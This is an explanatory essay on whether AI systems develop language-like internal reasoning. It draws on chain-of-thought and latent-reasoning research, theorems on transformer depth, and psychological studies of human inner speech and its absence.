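# Will AI systems come to think in words? Language-like internal reasoning as a learned strategy

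## What does it mean for a machine to think in words?

People often talk to themselves when they plan a journey, check a sum or try to keep their temper, sometimes aloud but more often silently. Psychologists call the silent version inner speech. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do something that looks similar when they sometimes write out pages of working before answering a hard question. The resemblance suggests that a capable learning system of any sort may develop an internal step, made of words or other symbols, between what it takes in and what it does. The system would develop this step because it improves its behaviour, without anyone having to build it in or ask for it.

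Talking to oneself changes nothing in the world and earns no reward by itself, so it is not obvious why a system that learns from its successes would keep doing it. Hanna and Corrado (2025) start from this puzzle in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They define thinking as actions that neither produce reward directly nor affect the agent's surroundings, but that lead the agent to behave in a way that earns more reward later. They call such an action, which changes only the agent's internal state, a thought action.

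The idea that AI systems will come to think in words combines two claims, that intermediate steps help a machine solve problems and that those steps will consist of words. Evidence for the first is easy to mistake for evidence for the second, but a machine could work through a problem in stages that nobody could put into words.

### How a language model produces a token

A language model handles text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single digit. Software turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes that list up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current token's list and the lists at earlier tokens, then adds it to the current token's list. The list partway up the stack is called the hidden state. According to *Verbalizable Representations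 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, the hidden state near the bottom encodes little more than which token has come in. At the top, multiplying the list by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these scores to choose a token, adds it to the text and starts again. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token.

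An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in today's leading models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A model of that size has about a hundred rounds of arithmetic to get from the text so far to the next token, whether the question is about the capital of France or a long division.

Developers train such a model in stages. They first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of human writing, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make whatever was rewarded more likely. An agent's policy is the rule, learned or given, by which it chooses its next action. Hanna and Corrado apply these terms to a language model. The situation is the prompt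 plus everything the model has written so far, an action is one more token, and the policy is the network's set of probabilities for that token. On a mathematics problem, the reward is usually a single 1, given at the end if the answer passes the check.

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working a person jots down while solving a hard mathematics problem.

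### One multiplication, done twice

A model that has to answer 12 × 34 at once receives "12 × 34 =" and must produce 408. If it writes one digit per token, from the left, it must start with the 4. The hundreds column by itself gives only 1 × 3 = 3. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1, making the first digit 4. So the network has to do most of the calculation in a single forward pass, before it writes the first digit.

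Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the general rule. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors $x_i$ and $y_j$, with 0 for any digit that a factor lacks. The total for column $k$ is then

$$t_k=u_{k-1}+\sum_{i=0}^{k} x_i\,y_{k-i}$$

where $u_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column to the right (0 for the first column). The last digit of $t_k$ goes into the product, and whatever stands in front of it is the carry $u_k$ into the next column. Through the carries, each digit of the product depends on the digit products in its own column and on those in every column to its right. Two four-digit numbers have sixteen such products.

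Now let the model write its working, in the format that Bai and colleagues use:

12 * 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408

The model first produces 48, which is 12 × 4. The software adds 48 to the text, so the next forward passes start from "12 * 34 = 48" and only need to compute 12 × 30. Once 360 is also in the text, the model only has to add 48 and 360 and then copy out the result, 408.

Later passes can also read the hidden states at earlier tokens, but each layer can read only those from the layer just below it. A result that took every layer to compute can therefore return to the first layer only as a written token. This is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes the written text as working memory that any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through.

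Training on written working can make an almost total difference to what a small network learns. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers using examples that gave only the question and the answer. It got fewer than 1 per cent right, and a twelve-layer version did no better. Training without the working does not always fail this badly, since they cite other work in which a two-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95 per cent. They also trained a two-layer network on examples that included the working, removing a few more tokens of the working in each round until none remained. That network reached 100 per cent while writing only the answer. The written steps had taught it a procedure that it then carried out inside its layers.

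A network with no written steps in its training also learned the task once the researchers added a training signal that pushed it to keep track of the running sum in its hidden states. Steps that a network computes without outputting them as text are unwritten reasoning. They are a reason not to conclude that a step must be in words just because it helps.

### Four things that get called internal reasoning

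Researchers use "internal reasoning" for several different things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

Written text is the plainest of them. Anyone with access to the output can read it, so calling it internal needs some justification. Hanna and Corrado count a token as part of the agent's thoughts if it has no effect on how the checker evaluates the response. By this standard, a chain of thought is internal in the same way as scratch paper in an exam where only the answers earn marks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes the stronger claim that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must reason through such text, and that people can by default understand it. The paper also allows that other relevant reasoning may not appear in the text.

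Some of that unwritten reasoning can be read as words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool that takes a hidden state from a model's middle layers and lists the words that such a state tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across a thousand sample texts. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, the tool returned "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the reply. The tool can only return single entries from the model's vocabulary, so its readings would look like words even if the underlying states were not word-like. Better evidence comes from suppressing these states. Anthropic reports that Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities, which suggests that it uses the word-like states for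 some of its reasoning.

A model can also reason in symbols that belong to no human language. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added tokens with no prior meaning to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to write a short string of them in place of ordinary written reasoning. In their illustration, a problem about a car's round trip takes eight steps of algebra in ordinary writing, or thirteen of the new tokens, beginning C, AE, F, A, BB. Both versions reach the answer of 120 km. They report performance comparable to that of ordinary written reasoning on mathematics, instruction following and questions that need several facts at once, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

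These codes were shaped by language, though. Early in training, the model had access to a worked solution in ordinary words when producing the codes, but only to the prompt and the codes when producing the answer, so the codes had to carry whatever was useful in the solution. The codes in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) are even closer to ordinary text. They come from images of written working, and a decoder can turn them back into text, so they are perhaps better thought of as shorthand.

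Finally, a model can reason in continuous states that have no verbal form. Coconut, a method that Ramji and colleagues describe, replaces some of the words in a chain of thought with vectors taken from the model's hidden states. Feeding hidden states back into the network in this way is called latent reasoning, and "neuralese" is a nickname for much the same idea. A looped transformer, also known as a model with recurrent depth, runs some of its layers several times per token. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer network runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which gives it eight layers' worth of processing with nothing written in between. Each pass through the loop sends the next a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers.

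According to Hashim, The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI used recurrent depth in its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, but he said the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which was released in 2023. If he is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

Whether a hidden state can be read as words depends partly on current tools. A vector that looks like noise today may turn out to be readable with better tools.

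### Three senses of "emerge"

Arguments about whether verbal reasoning "emerged" in some system often turn on what the word means.

A model may reason in words because it learned from people who did. Human writing is full of worked solutions, second thoughts and false starts, and a system that has learned to predict such writing will produce similar text, copying the style of human reasoning but not necessarily the exact words. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is partly how today's models know what to do with a chain of thought.

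Reward may also select a habit that the model already has. Suppose a base model works step by step on one attempt in twenty and is right more often when it does. Reinforcement learning will make those attempts more common, though no one has told the model to prefer them. The best-known possible example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek went straight from base training to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations of reasoning in between, though the prompt asked the model to think before answering. Hanna and Corrado prove, for a simplified agent, that reward will favour a new thought action only where the existing policy already does better after that action than before it.

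In the most demanding sense, a machine thinks in words if it sees no human language in training and still comes to reason in something like words. Evidence of this kind would count the most. An ordinary language model takes in and produces text, so if an extra written step helps it, that step will very likely be verbal. Its success with words is therefore weak evidence that a robot or a game-playing agent would come to use them. If one did, with no human text to imitate, that would be reason to think that words, or things much like them, are a good medium for thought in general.

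### Four tests

Four questions help to sort the evidence.

If a step was demonstrated in training, imitation is the default explanation for its later appearance. Sometimes designers build inner speech into the system, though it may still be useful. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), a model that handles both images and text describes clips of behaviour, another network learns to generate compressed versions of the descriptions, and the agent produces a new compressed description at regular intervals as it acts.

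A model could write pages of working that have no bearing on its answer. To test whether the working changes behaviour, researchers have to add, remove or alter a step and compare the results. Hanna and Corrado gave eleven openly available language models sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written into the prompt. Accuracy rose in every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from about 5 per cent to 96 per cent, and Llama-2-7b from 0 to 49 per cent. But the partial sums supplied were all correct, which left each model a single addition to do. The experiment therefore measures how much correct intermediate steps help a model that is given them. It doesn't test whether the model would write them unprompted.

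To be language-like, a system of separate symbols must also share two properties of words: its symbols keep roughly the same meaning from one use to the next, and they combine into new messages. Ramji and colleagues found that the frequencies of their abstract codes follow a power law, with a few codes very common and most of them rare, as with the words of natural languages. They take this as a sign that the model has learned meaningful concepts and reuses them. The evidence is weak, because things unrelated to language, such as the populations of cities, follow a similar curve.

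*Does it survive further optimisation?* A verbal step may help early in training and disappear as the agent improves, or it may persist while its wording drifts into something no person can read. In Hanna and Corrado's idealised setting, an optimal policy takes no thought actions, because each one delays the reward. Their small grid experiment shows part of this decline. The agent could either move or output a label, A or B, which had no effect on the grid. Earlier training had linked A with walking to one corner and B with walking to the opposite one. When later rewarded for visiting both corners in order, the agent learned to output A, walk, output B and walk back. Labels made up about 30 per cent of its actions at first, but their share fell as the agent improved and settled at about 15 per cent, or roughly two labels in a fourteen-step episode.

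## What does inner speech do for people?

People are the clearest example of learners that start without words and come to do some of their thinking in them. In 1934, the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky published the best-known account of how this happens.

### From conversation to silent speech

In Vygotsky's account, as Fernyhough and Borghi explain in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool* (2023), children first use speech with other people. Infants already interact with others, and they begin to use words in these exchanges as they learn language. For example, a parent says "now the other lace", and the child does it. Preschool children then direct the same language at themselves, talking aloud while they work on something difficult, whether or not anyone is listening. Psychologists call this private speech. Over time it becomes a mutter or a whisper, and finally goes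 silent.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives the example of a child learning to tie shoes in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*. The child has to remember the order of the moves, watch the right part of the lace and keep the goal in mind. Many cultures have rhymes that teach the steps, with rabbit ears for the loops. A child who recites one is using words to guide a nonverbal skill.

Vygotsky also held that speech loses words and grammar as it moves inward, because the speaker already knows what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) gives the example of someone who may think only "Here!" on finding a lost object, but will use fuller sentences to weigh a difficult decision. People can expand their inner speech again, and even say it aloud, when they are under stress or working on a hard problem.

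The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had noticed the same childhood monologues, but he took them for a side effect of not yet knowing how to hold a conversation, which would disappear once the child learned. Later research mostly favours Vygotsky. According to Buckner, self-directed speech increases when a task is more demanding, even in adults, and peaks earlier in children who do better on tests of intelligence and problem solving. The second finding is only a correlation, and bright children may do everything with language earlier. Some details of Vygotsky's theory are also in doubt. Fernyhough and Borghi note that researchers who ask people to describe moments of their experience do not always find the condensed speech he described.

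It is puzzling how telling yourself something you already know could help. Fernyhough and Borghi answer that speech does more than pass on information. Telling a driver to "slow down" can change what the driver does even if the driver already knows the speed, and people can use words on themselves in the same way. This is very close to what Hanna and Corrado call a thought action.

### What psychologists think it is for

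One likely use of inner speech is to support working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. People keep a phone number in mind by repeating it silently, and each repetition refreshes the sounds long enough to repeat them again. The psychologist Alan Baddeley calls this the phonological loop.

The philosopher Andy Clark, whose 1998 account Buckner summarises, adds several other uses. A word can direct attention to the part of a complicated scene that matters. Words can help people coordinate a plan in advance, which leaves less to decide as they go. People can also hold on to a sentence and revise it, as when a speaker silently drafts an answer to a difficult question after a talk.

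Some of the evidence for these uses comes from comparing people. Fernyhough and Borghi report that people who use more evaluative and motivational inner speech do better on non-verbal tests of focused attention, such as responding to one arrow while ignoring its neighbours. The link remains after accounting for intelligence and working memory capacity. There is also evidence that dieters make healthier choices when they address themselves by name instead of as "I". However, questionnaire research suggests that self-awareness is a better explanation than inner speech for how well people regulate their behaviour.

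### A language of thought that nobody speaks

All of these are ways that words might help people think. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a different claim in 1975, that thinking itself takes place in a language, though not in English or any other language people learn. Philosophers often call this language Mentalese.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for Mentalese in 1988 partly on the grounds that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. Someone who can think that Susan loves John, for example, can also think that John loves Susan, even if that thought has never occurred to them before. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that thoughts have parts, which the mind recombines by rule much as a speaker recombines words. If they are right, inner speech can at most express a thought that already exists in Mentalese. Their view also allows for a machine that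 reasons in recombinable symbols without using any human language.

Other philosophers think inner speech plays a larger role in thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, José Luis Bermúdez thinks that putting a thought into inner words can help to form it. Wade Munroe goes further, arguing that an inner word can be an essential part of a calculation. Someone doing a long sum in their head may recite "six" to remember a digit they will need later, much as a language model writes out the steps of a multiplication. Munroe argues that, on Baddeley's model, working memory stores only the sound of the word, so the person must interpret that sound as the number six before going on.

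Munroe's argument works only if working memory holds sounds and images but not meanings. Even then, a mental picture of the digit 6 would work as well as its name, so the argument would show only that a reasoner needs some symbol with a sound or a visual form, not that reasoning needs speech.

### Blocking inner speech

Psychologists can test whether people use inner speech in a task by having them repeat a word aloud while they do it, to try to block the inner speech. This technique is called articulatory suppression. Any second task is distracting, so a careful study also includes one that needs no words, such as tapping. If repeating a word impairs performance more than tapping does, the volunteers were probably relying on language.

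In one experiment that Fernyhough and Borghi describe, volunteers were worse at reproducing a series of hand movements while repeating words than while tapping five red marks in order. In another, volunteers watched videos and then built simple models, such as a birdhouse, from memory. Blocking inner speech during the videos reduced how many events they remembered, and how accurately, more than non-verbal competing tasks did. Neither task looks verbal, but people probably label the steps silently.

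*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) cites similar work on switching between tasks. People who alternate between adding and subtracting do worse if they have to repeat a word at the same time, but only when they must remember which operation comes next. Having a symbol or colour to show them the operation removes this effect, so inner speech seems to act here as a reminder when people have no other.

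Silent naming can also affect what people see. Mongolian has separate words for light and dark blue, and Mongolian speakers searched a display faster when the colours had different names. This advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one.

Other experiments found no role for inner speech. Blocking it did not affect how people conceptualised simple objects or pictured actions, and language did not explain why wine experts recognise wine smells better than novices. Fernyhough and Borghi suggest that inner speech helps mainly where naming or understanding something is hard. In line with this, articulatory suppression slows people down more when they sort abstract words than concrete ones.

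Experiments of this kind show how people habitually do a task, but they can't show that the task requires words, since someone who had never relied on inner speech might have learned to do it another way.

### People with little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan gave 1,037 people a questionnaire about how they think, then recruited 47 with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores. They proposed the name anendophasia for a lack of inner speech, although many people in the low group reported having some.

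All participants did four tasks. In the memory task, they saw five written words one at a time and then typed them in order. In the rhyming task, they saw two pictures and judged whether the names of the objects rhymed. In the arithmetic task, they added 3 to some numbers and subtracted 3 from others, and in one round they had to alternate between adding and subtracting without a cue. In the last task, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People are usually slower to tell two different dogs apart than a dog and a cat. If silent naming causes this delay, people with little inner speech should show a smaller delay.

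| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar words recalled in the right position, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in the right position, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct judgements, rhymes with similar spelling | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct judgements, rhymes with different spelling | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct answers when alternating without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |

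People with more inner speech remembered words better and were more accurate at rhyming, but showed no detectable difference in alternating between adding and subtracting. As usual, people responded more slowly to silhouettes of two animals of the same kind (923 milliseconds on average) than to those of a cat and a dog (843 milliseconds), but this delay did not vary with inner speech.

Ten of the 47 volunteers and 13 of the 46 said they had talked aloud to remember the words. Among them, people with little inner speech did about as well as people with a lot, and the pattern was similar for rhyming. Speech seems to have helped, whether silent or audible. But the volunteers chose whether to talk, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution because their study had less statistical power for these comparisons.

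The two tasks on which inner speech made a difference are both about words and their sounds, so the results do not show that it improves reasoning. The failures to find a difference on other tasks are not conclusive either, because with fewer than fifty people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium to large effects. Inner speech may still help slightly when people switch between tasks.

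It is unclear what people do in place of inner speech. Those who score low on both inner speech and visual imagery often say they "think in concepts". Researchers have also interrupted people at random moments to ask what was in their minds, and about 22 per cent of the reports fit what they call unsymbolised thinking. One participant was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, but was aware of no words or images.

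Nedergaard and Lupyan cannot tell whether people like this lack the mental processes behind inner speech or just don't notice them. A person might process language without hearing it in their head. In *Inner Speech*, Fernyhough (2026) thinks some people probably have no inner speech at all, but he doubts that current methods can identify them.

### Is language for thinking or for talking?

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that modern humans use language to communicate and do not depend on it to think. Some of the evidence is that languages have features that help listeners understand when their attention lapses or the room is noisy. Fedorenko told MIT News (2024) that such features would be irrelevant if language were mainly a tool for internal thought. This is a reasonable argument about what shaped languages,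 but people may well use language to think even if it developed for communication.

Their evidence from the brain bears more directly on thinking. It includes a double dissociation, in which either of two abilities can fail while the other survives. If someone with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can no longer form or understand sentences but can still reason, then reasoning does not need sentences. The reverse case is a person who uses language fluently but whose reasoning is impaired. Researchers can also find the parts of a healthy brain that process language and check whether they are active during other kinds of thinking. Fedorenko told MIT News that, on this evidence, the language mechanisms "are not really engaged".

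*Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, by the linguist Jeffrey Watumull (2024), is a direct reply. Watumull denies that language is for anything, and conjectures that it creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He argues from the philosophy of art and from the minimalist programme, a research programme on grammar started by Noam Chomsky. These arguments have much more to do with what language is than with how people who have lost it manage to reason.

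Research on aphasia gives a stronger reason for doubt. Buckner cites a 2021 study by Peter Langland-Hassan and colleagues in which people with aphasia could think in abstract categories but were slower and less accurate on tasks that required it. Fernyhough and Borghi add that adults with aphasia usually grew up with language. Language may have helped build abilities that now work without it, or that other mental processes can take over. Studies of adults with aphasia therefore cannot show whether someone who never had language would develop the same abilities.

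The evidence suggests that language helps people with some kinds of thinking, but that they can often use other means instead. This is compatible with the claim that language is *primarily* for communication. It is hard to reconcile with Plato's idea, which Buckner quotes, that thinking is a silent conversation of the soul with itself.

### A language model as the inner voice of a larger system

Building on this picture, Buckner suggests treating a language model as a model of the human language faculty, rather than asking, as people often do, whether it is intelligent or has a mind. He would make it one part of a larger AI system, in which it plays the role of inner speech.

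Buckner's reason is that a model trained only on text lacks much of what guides a person's words. It has no memories that last from one conversation to the next, no single viewpoint from which it perceives the world, no lasting goals and nothing like a visual imagination for trying out possibilities. It may reply angrily to an insult, but if the user deletes the insult from the prompt, the anger disappears. Buckner applies this description to models such as GPT-3 and allows that it may not fit more recent ones, since developers have added some of the missing parts.

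In the larger system, separate networks would handle perception, movement, memory and judging whether an action had succeeded. Each could add what it found to a shared text in ordinary language. The language model would read the text and write the next goal or instruction for the other networks to carry out. The language model would be slow because it produces one token at a time, but Buckner thinks this single narrow channel, which every part can read, could keep them all working on one plan. Google researchers have already built a robot along these lines.

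One of Buckner's examples, which does not involve a robot, is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four given numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 system by Yao and colleagues, has a language model propose operations. An evaluation step rules out those that cannot lead to 24, and the system can explore up to five options at a time before it commits to one. Buckner reports that it solved 74 per cent of the puzzles, against 7.3 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Tree of Thoughts has an advantage in this comparison because it does much more computation per puzzle. Its designers also specified the whole procedure, so its success does not show that a learning system would develop such a procedure by itself.

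Langland-Hassan objects to the idea that inner speech coordinates the parts of a mind, because an inner sentence is a string of imagined sounds, and sounds do not come with their own interpretation. The systems responsible for vision or movement would have to understand the sentence for it to guide them. Munroe and others reply that attention and control systems can give inner speech the content it needs.

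Buckner thinks machines could help settle this dispute. Neural networks are good at translating between text and images, so understanding the shared text may be less of a problem than philosophers supposed. Or the other networks may never understand the text well enough to use it. Citing Nedergaard and Lupyan, he treats inner speech as one strategy among several, along with counting on fingers and memorising things as pictures, and does not claim that a thinking system must have an inner voice.

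### How far the comparison with people goes

People seem to use inner speech to keep steps in order and to remember which rule applies when they have no external reminder. A machine that has to do these things with limited memory could benefit from some substitute for inner speech. There is less reason to expect the substitute to be verbal, since people with little inner speech switched between adding and subtracting about as well as everyone else.

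The comparison between children and language models fails because language comes at a different point in their development. Children can see, reach for things and want them before they say a word. Language later helps them organise skills they already have, as when a rhyme about rabbit ears helps a child who can already grasp shoelaces to tie them. A child who begins to talk through a puzzle is therefore using a new medium, while a language model starts from text and has no other medium in which to write out its reasoning.

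People also have more ways to manage without an inner voice, such as picturing a layout or counting on their fingers. An ordinary transformer relies on written tokens for its longer chains of reasoning, so going without words would probably impair it more than it would a person. A closer counterpart to Vygotsky's child would be an agent that learned to see and act before it learned language.

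## Why would writing intermediate steps help a machine?

There are two main explanations for why writing intermediate steps helps a transformer, even though it learns nothing new about the world from them. One is that a forward pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, and each token the model writes starts another pass. The other is that training text rarely mentions distantly related facts together, so a model often has to connect them through the facts in between.

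### Following a series of swaps

Suppose that five objects, A to E, stand in five numbered places, and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| places 3 and 4 | C B D A E |
| places 1 and 2 | B C D A E |
| places 3 and 5 | B C E A D |

The order of the swaps matters. Swapping places 3 and 4 before places 1 and 3 would give D B A C E instead of C B D A E, so a network can't find the answer by counting how often each swap occurs.

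The obvious method is to make the swaps one at a time, which takes four steps here and $n$ steps for $n$ swaps. A model that writes down each new arrangement only has to read the last arrangement and the next swap at each step, which takes a few layers however long the list is. A model that must answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into the layers it has.

A transformer could use fewer layers than there are swaps by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, and then merging the results in pairs. Four swaps take two rounds of merging, and 128 take seven. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve such tracking problems if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, but a model with a hundred layers could in principle follow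 a very long list of swaps in one pass.

Other calculations have no known shortcut. One example is to start with 3, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 101, and repeat, which gives 3, 9, 81, 97, 16 and so on. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitable numbers, even a huge number of processors working in parallel could not do this much faster than doing the squarings one after another. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a version of this problem, though it did not exactly meet the conjecture's conditions. The transformers had difficulty learning it without a chain of thought, but a single layer was enough when they used one.

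### What the theorems prove

Theorists ask how many tokens a transformer must write as the length of its input, $n$, grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer. $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to $t(n)$. $\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$ is the set it can solve with that much memory. A transformer can therefore do whatever a Turing machine does by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The table gives the consequences for chains of different lengths.

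| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems that a fixed number of rounds of parallel work can solve |
| about $\log n$ | at most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| about $n$ | at least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve |
| a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

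The swap problem belongs in the third row because a machine that tracks five objects needs only 120 states, one for each arrangement. The claim that a transformer cannot solve it without writing intermediate steps depends on an unproven but widely believed conjecture, written $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$. The conjecture is that circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

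Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs of what a chain makes possible also assume a slightly unusual transformer. Each attention head, the part that reads other tokens, gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest, and it cannot read the current token. Each layer can select part of the hidden state before rescaling it. The numbers inside the network become more precise as the text gets longer. Their proofs of the limits on what a chain can do need only the assumption about precision.

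Li and colleagues reach a similar result for networks whose precision is fixed. They prove that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of $T(n)$ logic gates can solve, where $T$ is any polynomial, by writing a number of tokens proportional to $T(n)$. Each pass looks up the values it needs, computes one gate and writes the output, a 0 or a 1, as a token. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. Their proof allows a different network for every input length and puts the circuit's wiring into the network by hand.

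These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they can be a poor guide to short ones. One theorem implies that a transformer with fixed precision and no chain will fail, on long enough strings, to tell whether the number of 1s is odd. Yet Li and colleagues' networks learned this kind of counting without a chain at the lengths they tested.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation it can do without going through a step that people can read, such as a written token. In a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bounds limit how much reasoning the models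 could do without writing it down, though the models may do far less unwritten reasoning than the bounds allow.

### How far one pass gets in practice

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a version of the five-object problem where each move can rearrange all five. Some networks learned to write the arrangement after every move. Others had to predict the same arrangements during training but could not read them back. Without a chain to read, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 per cent, the same as guessing one object in five. The benefit of a chain therefore does not seem to come only from giving a network more to learn from.

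*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many moves a network can follow in a single pass. The study used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, because with all 120 a network could rule out half of the possible answers by tracking whether the number of swaps was odd or even. The networks saw the correct running result after every move in training, so they did not lack guidance. Networks with two layers could follow about 8 moves, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Networks that wrote down every result were right every time, at every length tested, up to 128 moves.

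The one-pass figures are well above one move per layer, which suggests that the networks learned to merge moves. The figures also show that the limit exists, at least for small networks.

### Connecting facts that never appear together

A limit on depth does not explain why writing down a single easy step would help. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of asking a model about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two links it has learned well, from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate.

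The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose weather reports tell a model how often cold nights bring ice, and bus company reports tell it how often buses run late on icy roads, but nothing it has read mentions cold nights and late buses together. Ice forms on 80 per cent of cold nights. Buses run late on 70 per cent of icy mornings and 10 per cent of others. If cold delays buses only by causing ice, then

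$$P(\text{late}\mid\text{cold})=0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.1=0.58$$

In general, for a variable $B$ that carries all of the influence of $A$ on $C$,

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

A model that answers directly has no examples of the pair, so it tends to answer with the overall rate of late buses. If one night in five is cold, and ice forms on 5 per cent of the others, that rate is only 22 per cent.

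On any one attempt, the model writes either "ice" or "no ice" and then estimates 0.7 or 0.1, so a single written step does not carry out the whole sum. Only the average over many attempts comes close to 0.58.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that intermediate steps reduce bias in a simple case, where variables form a line and each depends only on the one before. The learner is trained only on neighbouring pairs, and its training pulls its estimates towards treating all values as equally likely. For any two variables that are not neighbours, its estimate is then less biased if it works through the variables in between than if it guesses directly.

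They tested the idea on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables connected at random. For each world, they trained a separate small transformer on a million samples, each listing values such as "X42=1" for a cluster of nearby variables. They also chose 25 pairs of variables in each world that strongly predicted each other without being directly connected, and never let the two appear in the same sample. They then had the network estimate one from the other.

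The networks estimated probabilities more accurately when they generated other variables first. They did almost as well with variables they had picked themselves as with the ideal ones, while irrelevant variables did not help. Generating other variables first brought no comparable benefit when the training samples contained nearly all the variables, or when the clusters grouped variables that had little influence on one another. For pairs that had appeared together in training, the networks trained on clusters of related variables were almost perfect without any intermediate steps.

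Clusters also made learning faster. A network that trained on them and generated intermediate variables was very accurate after about 120 million tokens. A network that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even when its samples included the pairs in question.

These networks were trained without worked solutions or rewards. They wrote useful steps because each variable in their training data usually appeared with others close to it. In about 70 per cent of cases, the variables they wrote carried all of the influence from the starting variable to the target. Ordinary text may therefore teach a model to take useful steps even when the text contains no reasoning, although real text is much messier than a hundred yes-or-no variables.

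The two explanations are independent. Adding layers would not give a model experience of a pair it has never seen, and a two-layer network would still lack room for 128 moves however many examples it trained on.

### What a discrete symbol adds

A model could reuse an intermediate result by keeping it as a vector, without writing it as a token. One advantage of writing the token is that it removes small errors. Suppose a hidden state stands for the number 7 but has drifted to 7.01. If the model writes "7", the next step starts from exactly 7. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls this a "discretization-reset".

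Errors in a continuous state carry over from one step to the next. If each step multiplies an error by 1.5, an error of 0.01 grows to more than 30 in twenty steps. Even if the steps do not magnify errors, new ones keep adding up. Rounding to a token removes small errors, but not those large enough to change the token. If a model writes 8 instead of 7, later steps will build on that mistake unless the model detects it.

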